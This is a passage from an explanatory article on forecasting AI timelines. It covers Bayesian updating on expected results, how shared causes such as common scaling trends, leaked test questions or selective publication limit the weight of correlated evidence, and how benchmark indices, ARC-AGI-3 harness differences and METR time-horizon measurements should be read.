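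The data partly support both sides. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, make many small revisions, and rounding these off makes their near-term forecasts worse, according to the two men. But when Augenblick and Rabin applied their measure to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, they found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Prices in a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount, once the researchers removed some high-frequency noise. Evidence about AI arrives between launches as well as at them, so I would expect frequent small revisions to a timeline, but the tournament results suggest that the usual error is to move too much.

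### Whether an expected success is evidence

A success everyone expected is weak evidence, unless its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, in which case it is no evidence. By Bayes' rule, seeing a result E multiplies the probability of a claim H by P(E | H) / P(E). Since P(E | H) can't exceed 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1 / P(E). If the forecaster was 90% sure of a success, seeing it can raise a 20% forecast to 22.2% at most.

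A participant in one online discussion took nearly the opposite view, arguing that if a new model beats the last one and your timelines don't get shorter, then either your old timelines or your new ones were inaccurate. The participant compared each new model to the toss of a biased coin, with heads meaning that the model follows the scaling laws. Separating two ways in which a success can raise a forecast helps in judging this comparison.

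In the first, the forecaster doesn't know the chance of success and learns about it from each trial. Laplace's rule covers the simplest case. If every possible chance of success is equally likely at the start, then after s successes in n trials the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

To see why, we can treat the unknown chance of success as a mark placed at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial adds another random point and succeeds if that point lands below the mark. After n straight successes, the mark is the highest of n + 1 points. The next trial fails only if its point lands above the mark, making it the highest of n + 2 points, which has a chance of 1 / (n + 2).

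Before any trial the rule gives 50%. The first success raises this to 67%, but the sixth raises it only from 86% to 88%. A failure in the sixth trial would have lowered it to 75%. A forecaster who has watched many larger models beat smaller ones is well along this sequence and should learn little from the next. (The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, which becomes doubtful when developers change their methods or scale far beyond past experience.)

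In the participant's example, a coin is known to land heads 80% of the time, and the question is whether three tosses will all be heads. At first the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. After one head it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The forecaster has learned nothing about the coin, which still has an 80% chance of landing heads on the next toss. The probability rose because only two more heads are needed instead of three.

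Some AI forecasts depend on a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose AI needs three more tenfold increases in compute before it can complete month-long projects, and each increase has an 89% chance of keeping to the scaling curve. The chance that all three will is 70%. Once the first has done so, that chance rises to 79%, and the forecast rises by the same proportion, from 20% to 22.5%, even though the forecaster expected the result. The same reasoning applies to a series of data centres that developers must finance and build one after another.

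A success that arrives two years late may lower the forecast, because getting three heads by 2030 is harder if each toss takes longer than planned. The coin comparison also doesn't apply to a step that the claim doesn't require. If someone thinks the projects need an undiscovered method, another model that lands on the old curve gives them no reason to raise their forecast. A second developer repeating a step that the first has already taken doesn't complete another required step either.

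The replies in the discussion were mostly good. One commenter said that a coin has two outcomes, while a model can do worse than expected, as expected or better, and the middle outcome needn't move a forecast in any particular direction. Another pointed out that nobody knows the probability that scaling laws will keep holding, and that a model can beat its predecessor while falling well short of the curve. In that case timelines should get longer, which is enough to refute the original claim as stated. A third went too far, arguing that a model below some level of power gives no information about what happens once AI reaches that level. That may be true, but progress towards the level is plainly evidence about when AI will reach it.

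The participant answered that a forecast could stay exactly the same only through overconfidence or extraordinary luck. This is partly right, because few results are exactly as likely if the forecast event happens as if it doesn't. But in the earlier table, the "as expected" result moved the forecast by 1.3 points, which is too little for most people who publish a round number to change it.

### Opposite revisions from one result

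Two careful forecasters can also read the same result and move their forecasts in opposite directions. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* (2025) discusses METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months over six years, and perhaps faster recently. The article defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI capable of replacing most workers, or at least most remote ones. It first concluded that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

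A commenter objected, citing conservation of expected evidence. If a trend that put month-long software tasks 20 years away would have lengthened your timelines, then a trend that put those tasks five years away, or perhaps two and a half, must shorten your timelines relative to that. But the commenter added that someone who had expected an even faster trend could reasonably lengthen their timelines. Another commenter suggested that someone who had given 50% to AGI by 2027 should lower that estimate a bit, someone at 20–25% should stay about the same, and someone at 10% or less should probably go up.

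The same result can move people's forecasts in opposite directions without violating Bayes' rule. A single likelihood ratio would push everyone the same way, but the ratio depends on what else each person believes. Suppose AI progress may be slow, middling or fast, and the chance of AGI by 2027 is 0%, 25% or 75% respectively. Suppose also that the observed trend is twice as probable at the middling speed as at either of the others.

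| Forecaster | Slow | Middling | Fast | AGI by 2027, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 35% | 55% | 50% | 44% |
| Second | 45% | 35% | 20% | 24% | 24% |
| Third | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 13% |

The first forecaster saw fast progress as the main alternative to middling progress, so the result lowers their probability of AGI by 2027, with a likelihood ratio of 0.77. The third saw slow progress as the main alternative, so the result raises their probability, with a ratio of 1.34. Both agree on how probable the trend was at each speed of progress, and the result brings their forecasts closer together.

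The direction can even change within one person. A reader in the same thread moved to shorter timelines after seeing a preliminary version that showed only the recent, faster trend, and then moved most of the way back on seeing the longer one. (Over the nine months after the study, time horizons rose about sixfold, according to METR (2026), which is closer to the faster trend.)

A new model can score exactly as expected and still give forecasters reason to change their timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model. This was some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from more pretraining than from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who had expected the next advance to come from pretraining would have reason to lengthen their timeline.

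## Calculating the weight of results that share a cause

So far, each likelihood ratio has covered a single result. But scaling results tend to arrive in groups, because several developers release larger models within months of each other. Multiplying their separate ratios is correct only if the results are conditionally independent. A forecaster who suspects they aren't needs one joint ratio for the whole group.

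### The common-cause model

A common cause is a single fact that makes several observations likely at once. Here the fact is that scaling keeps working. Call it S, and let H be the claim that the capability arrives by the stated date. H bears on S, because scaling is more likely to have kept working in a future where the capability arrives in time. S bears on each result E. Nothing links H directly to a result, so once the forecaster knows whether scaling keeps working, the truth of H makes no further difference to the next model's chances. (These links describe what is evidence for what. In the order of causes, S helps to bring about H.)

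The model needs four numbers. Suppose scaling keeps working with a probability of 90% if H is true and 45% if H is false. A new model gives a good result with a probability of 90% if scaling keeps working and 30% if it doesn't, since better data or methods can still produce a gain. The chance of one good result is then:

if H is true: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

if H is false: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.57

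The likelihood ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.57, or 1.47. If the results are independent once S is known, the ratio for n good results is:

(0.9 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.3ⁿ) / (0.45 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.55 × 0.3ⁿ)

It is a mistake to raise the whole ratio of 1.47 to the power n, because this treats S as independent for each result, as if scaling could be working for one developer and have failed for the next. The table starts from a forecast of 20%.

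| Good results | Joint ratio | Forecast | Separate ratios multiplied | Mistaken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 27% | 1.47 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 31% | 2.17 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 32% | 3.20 | 44% |
| 5 | 1.99 | 33% | 6.95 | 63% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 33% | 48 | 92% |

The joint ratio can never exceed P(S | H) / P(S | not H), which is 0.9 / 0.45, or 2. To see why, let A be the probability of all the results if S is true and B their probability if S is false. The ratio is then:

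(0.9A + 0.1B) / (0.45A + 0.55B)

Doubling the bottom gives 0.9A + 1.1B, which is at least as large as the top, so the top can't be more than twice the bottom. This is true for any A and B, and the same argument works with other numbers whenever S is more probable if H is true. Any other causes the results share change how fast the ratio approaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself.

Good scaling results, however many there are, can at most prove that scaling keeps working (S), which would put the forecast at 33%. Five good results already raise the forecaster's probability of S from 54% to 99.7%, so more of them would barely raise the forecast. Proof that scaling had stopped would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.55, or 0.18, and would lower the forecast to about 4%, the lowest that scaling results can take it.

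The ceiling depends mostly on how likely scaling is to keep working even if the capability doesn't arrive. If the forecaster had put this probability at 80% instead of 45%, no number of good results could have raised the forecast above 22%. At 20%, they could have raised it to 53%. Two people who disagree about how much a run of successful models should move a timeline may actually disagree about this probability, in which case counting more models won't settle it.

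Pilditch and colleagues put numbers on their thunderstorm example, which has the same structure, with the weather report in the place of S. They start at 50% and suppose that weather reports are right 80% of the time. Alex's opinion raises the probability of a storm to 68%. Jessie's raises it to 82% if she heard a different report, and a third friend with a third separate report would raise it to about 91%. If Jessie heard the same report as Alex, her opinion raises the probability to 76%. It still adds something because friends don't always pass on a forecast correctly, and two matching accounts make it clearer what the forecast was. But hearing the report directly would give 80%, so the probability shouldn't go above that, however many friends heard the same report.

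### Taking the results one at a time

A forecaster can reach the same answer without a formula for S, by judging each new result's likelihood ratio given all the earlier ones. For three results:

joint ratio = ratio for E₁ × ratio for E₂ given E₁ × ratio for E₃ given E₁ and E₂

This is exact however the results depend on each other, because the probability of several events is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. With the same numbers as before:

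| Good result | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 57% | 1.47 |
| Second, after one | 88% | 73% | 1.21 |
| Third, after two | 89% | 83% | 1.08 |
| Fourth, after three | 90% | 87% | 1.03 |
| Fifth, after four | 90% | 89% | 1.01 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 1.99. By the fifth result, someone who believes H and someone who rejects it expect nearly the same thing. "Earlier results" must include everything the forecaster knew when setting the 20%, so the next launch probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

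The order of the results doesn't change the total, but it affects how much of the total is attributed to each result. The fifth model would have had a ratio of 1.47 if it had come out first, so it makes little sense to ask which of the five was the important one.

After a long run of successes, a failure also changes the forecast little. A failure at the start would have lowered the forecast from 20% to 8.5%. After four successes, a failure lowers it only from 33% to 31%, because the forecaster is by then 99% sure of S and attributes the failure to that particular model. This small change is correct if the failed model was much like the others. If it was trained with far more compute than any of them, the earlier successes are weaker evidence about it, and the forecaster should have given it a lower chance of success beforehand.

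An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, applies the method to a person whose theory of AI did not predict GPT-4. That should count against the theory, and more so if the person also hadn't expected developers to control such a model by training it on people's ratings of its answers. But suppose a new paper then shows that LoRA, a way to retrain a model with fewer computing resources, works on GPT-4 as well. Almost any theory would predict this given what the person already knows, so it barely counts further against theirs, even if a rival theory had predicted the specific technique.

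The same essay describes how people can make this error without multiplying anything. They remember several gut reactions that all pointed the same way and feel they have overwhelming evidence, when they really had the same reaction each time. The essay suggests checking whether any of the evidence seemed revelatory when it came in. If none did, but the likelihood ratios multiply to a huge number, the ratios are probably wrong.

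Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know how the results depend on one another. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) looks for the strategy with the best payoff under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that strategy uses a single source and ignores the rest. More complicated decisions can justify using several sources, up to a limit set by the decision. Most forecasters don't need to be this strict, because they usually know something about how two AI models came to be alike.

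### The effective number of observations

There is a simpler correction for measurements of a quantity. Suppose eight teams estimate how quickly AI time horizons are doubling, and each estimate has a typical error of one month. If the errors are independent, the average of the eight has a typical error of 0.35 months. If the errors are correlated, the average is less accurate, and the effective number of observations is how many independent estimates would have done as well:

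effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between any two of their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance v, the variance of the sum contains n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent estimates has variance v / m, and setting the two equal gives m. (An appendix to *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no votes.)

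With r = 0.8, the eight estimates are worth 8 / 6.6, or about 1.2, independent estimates, and their average has a typical error of 0.91 months. More teams would hardly help, since the effective number can't exceed 1 / r, which is 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be very low. A similar limit applies when one language model rates the same item many times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89 for the model with the least correlated ratings.

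*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows where such a correlation can come from. In the study, 15 language models answered 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, hundreds of times each. Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a typical correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Nearly all of this correlation came from a common cause, the model's usual error on each question, which it repeated from one answer to the next. Once the researchers allowed for that error and for differences between runs, the remaining errors in two answers were almost uncorrelated.

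The formula assumes that all the estimates are about equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated and that the forecaster takes a simple average. Unequal correlations may not matter much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes according to the formula, and 2.16 according to a method that doesn't assume equal correlations.

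A bias that every estimate shares is a worse problem, because a constant error doesn't show up in r. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, every model's answers were too high on average. Averaging the answers of all 15 models did not reduce this bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

The formula suits measurements better than tests of a claim. It describes how precisely an average estimates a number, while a test of H requires the probability of the results if H is true and again if it is false. Raising a single result's ratio to the power of the effective number can therefore give the wrong answer. In the common-cause example, the true limit of the combined ratio is 2, however many good results there are. The correlation between results is 0.24 if H is true and 0.36 if H is false, so the formula would treat an unlimited number of good results as either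 4.1 or 2.8 independent ones, and raising 1.47 to those powers gives 5.0 or 2.9. In the earlier example of two tests with leaked questions, the results were independent if the claim was true and identical if it was false, so no single value of r can describe how they were related.

### Causes that AI results share

None of this arithmetic helps a forecaster who hasn't noticed that the results have something in common. AI results can share causes in at least six ways:

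- Architecture: most large language models are transformers, the network design that GPT-3 used, so a strength or limit of the design will appear in all of them.
- Training data: developers draw on much of the same public text, and test questions that leak into it can raise everyone's scores together.
- Base model: many products and research findings come from further training of one underlying model, as with the techniques for controlling GPT-4.
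- Laboratory: one team's habits affect all its experiments, as with the training setting that Kaplan's team left unadjusted.
- Growth in compute: developers have been scaling up their training runs at the same time, so their new models may all improve for the same reason.
- Selective publication: developers choose which results to announce, and successes make better announcements.

The effect of selective publication is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with the same chances as in the common-cause example, and publishes the best three. Three published successes then show only that at least three of the ten tests went well. That is almost certain if scaling keeps working, but it also has a 62% chance of happening if scaling has stopped. The ratio for H falls from 1.92 to 1.22, and the forecast rises from 20% to 23% instead of 32%.

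To find shared causes, a forecaster can ask what would have made one result fail while the others succeeded. If five developers train similar transformers on similar text, it is hard to think of much besides bad luck. If a sixth uses a different architecture, its model might have failed because the new design doesn't scale, so its success adds evidence that the other five could not. The possible failure also has to be relevant to the claim. A power cut might have ruined one training run, but the lack of one is no evidence about timelines. The forecaster should then ask what could have made all the results succeed even if the claim were false, such as a leaked test.

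Coming from different companies is weak evidence that models make independent errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different ones. They also caution that a correlation doesn't identify its cause. Similar training text, peculiarities of the questions and errors in the answer key would all produce the same pattern, although removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error only slightly. Both studies measured mistakes on individual questions, not how benchmark scores rise together, so their values of r shouldn't be used directly in a forecast.

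### When dependence strengthens the evidence

Dependent results usually support a claim less than independent ones, but there are exceptions. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two instruments, where each instrument is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device. Which pair of readings confirms a hypothesis more depends on how a bad instrument behaves.

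Imagine two AI benchmarks of this kind. The first has a 20% chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, it passes a random 20% of models. The second has a 50% chance of being sound, and if it is unsound, it passes a random 80% of models. A single pass on either has a likelihood ratio of 2.25 for the claim that the model has the ability it tests.

| Evidence | First kind of benchmark | Second kind of benchmark |
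|---|---|---|
| One pass | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| A pass on each of two separate benchmarks | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Two passes on one benchmark | 7.25 | 2.56 |

An unsound benchmark of the first kind would pass a model twice only 4% of the time, so the second pass is good evidence that the benchmark is sound, which makes both passes count for more. An unsound benchmark of the second kind would pass a model twice 64% of the time, so the second pass is only weak evidence that the benchmark is sound. In general, repeating one test is better than using different tests when (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than a half, where r is the chance that the test is sound and a is the chance that an unsound one gives a pass. This requires both a and r to be below 50%. Claveau and Grenier describe a later model, by Claveau, in which varied evidence likewise does worse only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

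This exception probably rarely applies to product launches. A benchmark with leaked questions is unsound in the second way, because nearly every model passes it. The exception could matter for a difficult new test that models would almost never pass by accident.

Another exception involves sources that disagree. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, imagine two experts who investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The starting probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In the dependent case, Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. Her error rate falls to 10% if Campbell was right and rises to 40% if he was wrong.

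Suppose Bailey reports sabotage and Campbell reports none. If the experts worked separately, their reports cancel out and the probability of sabotage stays at 50%. If Bailey had read Campbell's report, the probability rises to 60%, because she disagreed despite knowing Campbell's opinion. When only Bailey's report is available, the probability is also higher if she had read Campbell's, at 84% compared with 80%. But if both experts report sabotage, the probability is higher if they worked separately, at 94% compared with 90%. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove that dependent reports can provide stronger support than independent ones when reports are incomplete or contradictory.

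The size of the benefit depends on how much Bailey gains from reading a correct report and loses from reading a wrong one. The 2018 paper calls this an open question. Its 200 participants gave median guesses of 15% and 36% for her two error rates, and using those figures lowers the 84% to 81% and the 60% to 52%. For AI, the example suggests giving a little extra weight to an evaluator who has read a developer's favourable report and still fails the model, but no extra weight to a series of announcements that all agree.

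### Evidence that gets past the ceiling

More results of the same kind can't get past the ceiling, but evidence that bears on H by a route other than S can. If that evidence is conditionally independent of the scaling results, the forecaster should multiply in its full likelihood ratio, without discounting it for double counting. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) gives the example of a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the babies who test positive on one test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on another, 20% do. If the tests are conditionally independent, a baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait. The second test looks weak, but raising a probability from 1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25. Common answers in the paper's surveys ranged from 14% to 76%.

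To check whether a result supports H beyond showing that scaling will keep working, the forecaster can imagine already knowing that it will, and ask whether the result would still favour H. In the month-long projects example, the forecaster had given a 20% chance that scaling alone would make models capable of the projects in time, and a 50% chance that models would keep improving but the projects would need a missing method. If the forecaster knew for certain that models would keep improving, only these two possibilities would remain, and the forecast would be 20 out of 70, or 29%.

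If another model beats its predecessor on the usual benchmarks, the forecast stays at 29%, because that result was almost certain under either claim. If a model completes a fifth of the week-long projects, the forecast rises to 57%, because that result had a 50% chance if scaling is enough and a 15% chance if a method is missing. Results from further tests with week-long projects would also share causes, so the forecaster would have to judge how likely each one is given the earlier ones.

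## Tracing published results to separate measurements

A headline rarely includes the source of its number, so a forecaster who wants to know what several results share has to trace each one to its source. Some of the repetition in AI news comes from developers reporting one model's scores on many benchmarks. Testers also run one model under several set-ups, and several organisations may cite the same dataset.

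### One model on many benchmarks

A launch announcement may list a dozen record scores. The more closely these scores move together from model to model, the fewer separate observations they provide, possibly only one.

For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language skills. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trains by one recipe at several sizes. They then applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to the scores.

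Both methods start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If the models that do well in one column also do well in the others, a single number per model, multiplied by a fixed weight for each benchmark, will reproduce most of the table. The method finds the numbers and weights that leave the smallest errors. It then subtracts this shared component and looks for the next pattern in what is left. (Factor analysis also sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, while principal component analysis treats all the variation alike.)

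The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mostly programming. As a rough guide, if all eight scores varied equally and every pair were equally correlated, a share of 80% would mean a correlation of about 0.77 and an effective number of observations of 1.25. These figures describe the whole sample, from small models to large ones, and two leading models of similar strength may differ more in their particular skills than the figures suggest.

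Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's position on the component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. The line explained over 90% of the variation within a family. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but when a larger model from a known family sets eight record scores, they mostly reflect the developer's use of more compute and should not be treated as eight separate findings.

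Even a test that looks quite different from earlier ones may add little new evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to models weaker than GPT-3.5, then used only GPT-4's scores on simple benchmarks to predict accurately how well it would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. GPT-4 already existed, so this was a test on held-out data and not a true forecast.

### Which skills grow with size

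*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied factor analysis to the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions on six benchmarks. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In the paper's preferred version of the analysis, each model has a general ability and a specific ability for each benchmark, and each question draws on the general ability and the one for its benchmark. The paper then estimated how each ability changes with a tenfold increase in parameters, adjusting for who submitted the model and how the submitter had tuned it.

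| Ability | Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR ("soft" reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH (assorted hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

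The changes are in units of the fitted ability scale. Reliability is the square of the change divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the estimate. A value near 1 means that the estimate is large compared with its own variation, and a value near 0 means that it could easily be noise. (The paper's text calls the effect on MuSR small and negative, but its table gives a small positive number. With a reliability of 0.07, neither sign deserves any weight.)

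Larger models score higher on BBH only because they have more of the general ability. A forecaster who has already counted a gain in general ability should therefore give very little extra weight to a matching gain on BBH or GPQA. Knowledge is an exception, because the ability specific to MMLU-Pro also grew with size, though less reliably. Instruction following depends much more on tuning. One kind of instruction tuning raised the ability specific to IFEval by 1.82 and lowered the one specific to MuSR by 1.03, so a jump on IFEval is better evidence about a developer's tuning than about scale.

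The sample itself involves double counting, because many entries are retrained, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and correct for it by grouping entries by submitter, though different submitters can start from the same base model. First place on such a ranking is also weak evidence that a model has the highest general ability. When they ranked the models by general ability alone, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed within the top tenth.

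### Why one component need not be one ability

Suppose eight benchmarks measured eight abilities with nothing in common except that each improves with model size. If differences in size produce four-fifths of the variation in every score, any two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The first component then explains (1 + 7 × 0.8) / 8 of the variation, or 82.5%, which is about what Ruan and colleagues found. If only the choice of models changed, to a large sample of models that were all the same size, the correlations would vanish and the first component would explain only about an eighth of the variation.

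Ruan and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the researcher chooses. Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random and found that their more flexible versions could still fit the data well. Every version they tried also underestimated how strongly questions on different benchmarks were related. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the factors correspond to real abilities.

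Whether the eight benchmark scores rise together because of a single ability or a larger training budget hardly matters for avoiding double counting, since they share a cause either way. It matters more for extending the trend to an untested task. If month-long projects need an ability that none of the eight benchmarks measures, a rise in the scores' shared component may be weak evidence of when AI will have that ability.

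### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that condenses many benchmarks into one number per model. The number of benchmarks stood at 41 in Epoch AI's overview. Few models have taken all of them, so the index relies on overlaps: if some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

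expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on average when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An example from Epoch shows how one capability gain can appear as several published results. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI gain is more than twice as large, but both gains reflect the same ten-point rise in capability.

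When a new model has a long list of scores, a forecaster can estimate its general capability from most of them, use that estimate to predict its score on a remaining test, and compare the prediction with the actual score. If the model gets 73% on ARC-AGI and the prediction was 72%, the result adds almost no new information. If it gets 90% on WeirdML and the prediction was 59%, something besides general capability is probably involved, such as training on similar tasks or a new skill.

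The index has risen fairly steadily since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. A later Epoch estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, was 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 12 points a year, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. A record set four months after the last one should therefore beat it by about five points, and someone who knows the trend should change their forecast only in response to how far the gain differs from five.

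A straight line on this scale does not prove that AI itself is improving at a constant rate. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. It also argues that benchmarks are not independent of the models they test. If researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current models can almost do, the index will reflect those choices as well as the models' capabilities.

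### One model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every developer's models, and the model has to decide which notes to keep as the game goes on. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard score compares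 models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model can do with its developer's own tools for managing context.

The two published scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from a lower one.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
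| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting than at the highest without them. Its score with the features barely depended on effort, whereas on the Standard harness it varied by 45 points.

These are two measurements of the same model, so neither shows an advance over the other. A forecast should count only what the second score adds to the first. The second score adds evidence that most of Astra's failures on the Standard harness came from losing track of its earlier work, not from an inability to solve the games. A forecaster who counted a jump to 62.7% and then a further jump to 99.9% would be counting a change of software as a new generation of model.

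People can make the opposite mistake by comparing models across harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain. But OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations greatly improved Sol's results. The older model could therefore have achieved part of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9%.

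In the same tests, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels when it ran with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI repeated both this figure and the 99.9% in its launch announcement. A reader could easily count these four claims as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one model playing one set of games.

The Standard score is better for measuring how fast models are improving, because its conditions stay fixed. The Provider Adapter score comes from conditions closer to those of the month-long projects, where a developer would use every tool it has. The games are still a poor substitute for those projects. ARC Prize notes that the games have closed-ended goals and predictable mechanics, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

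### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long a model can run without help. Models often finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

As METR (2026) describes the method, the test suite has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the length of the rest. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

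chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, with h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A report that both horizons have grown therefore gives two summaries of the same set of tests.

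The method works best when the model fails a fair number of tasks that are longer than its horizon. By 2026, few such tasks were left for the best models. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but had human timings for only five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If a later model were reported to have a 30-hour horizon on the same suite, that figure would mostly reflect the shape of the fitted curve.

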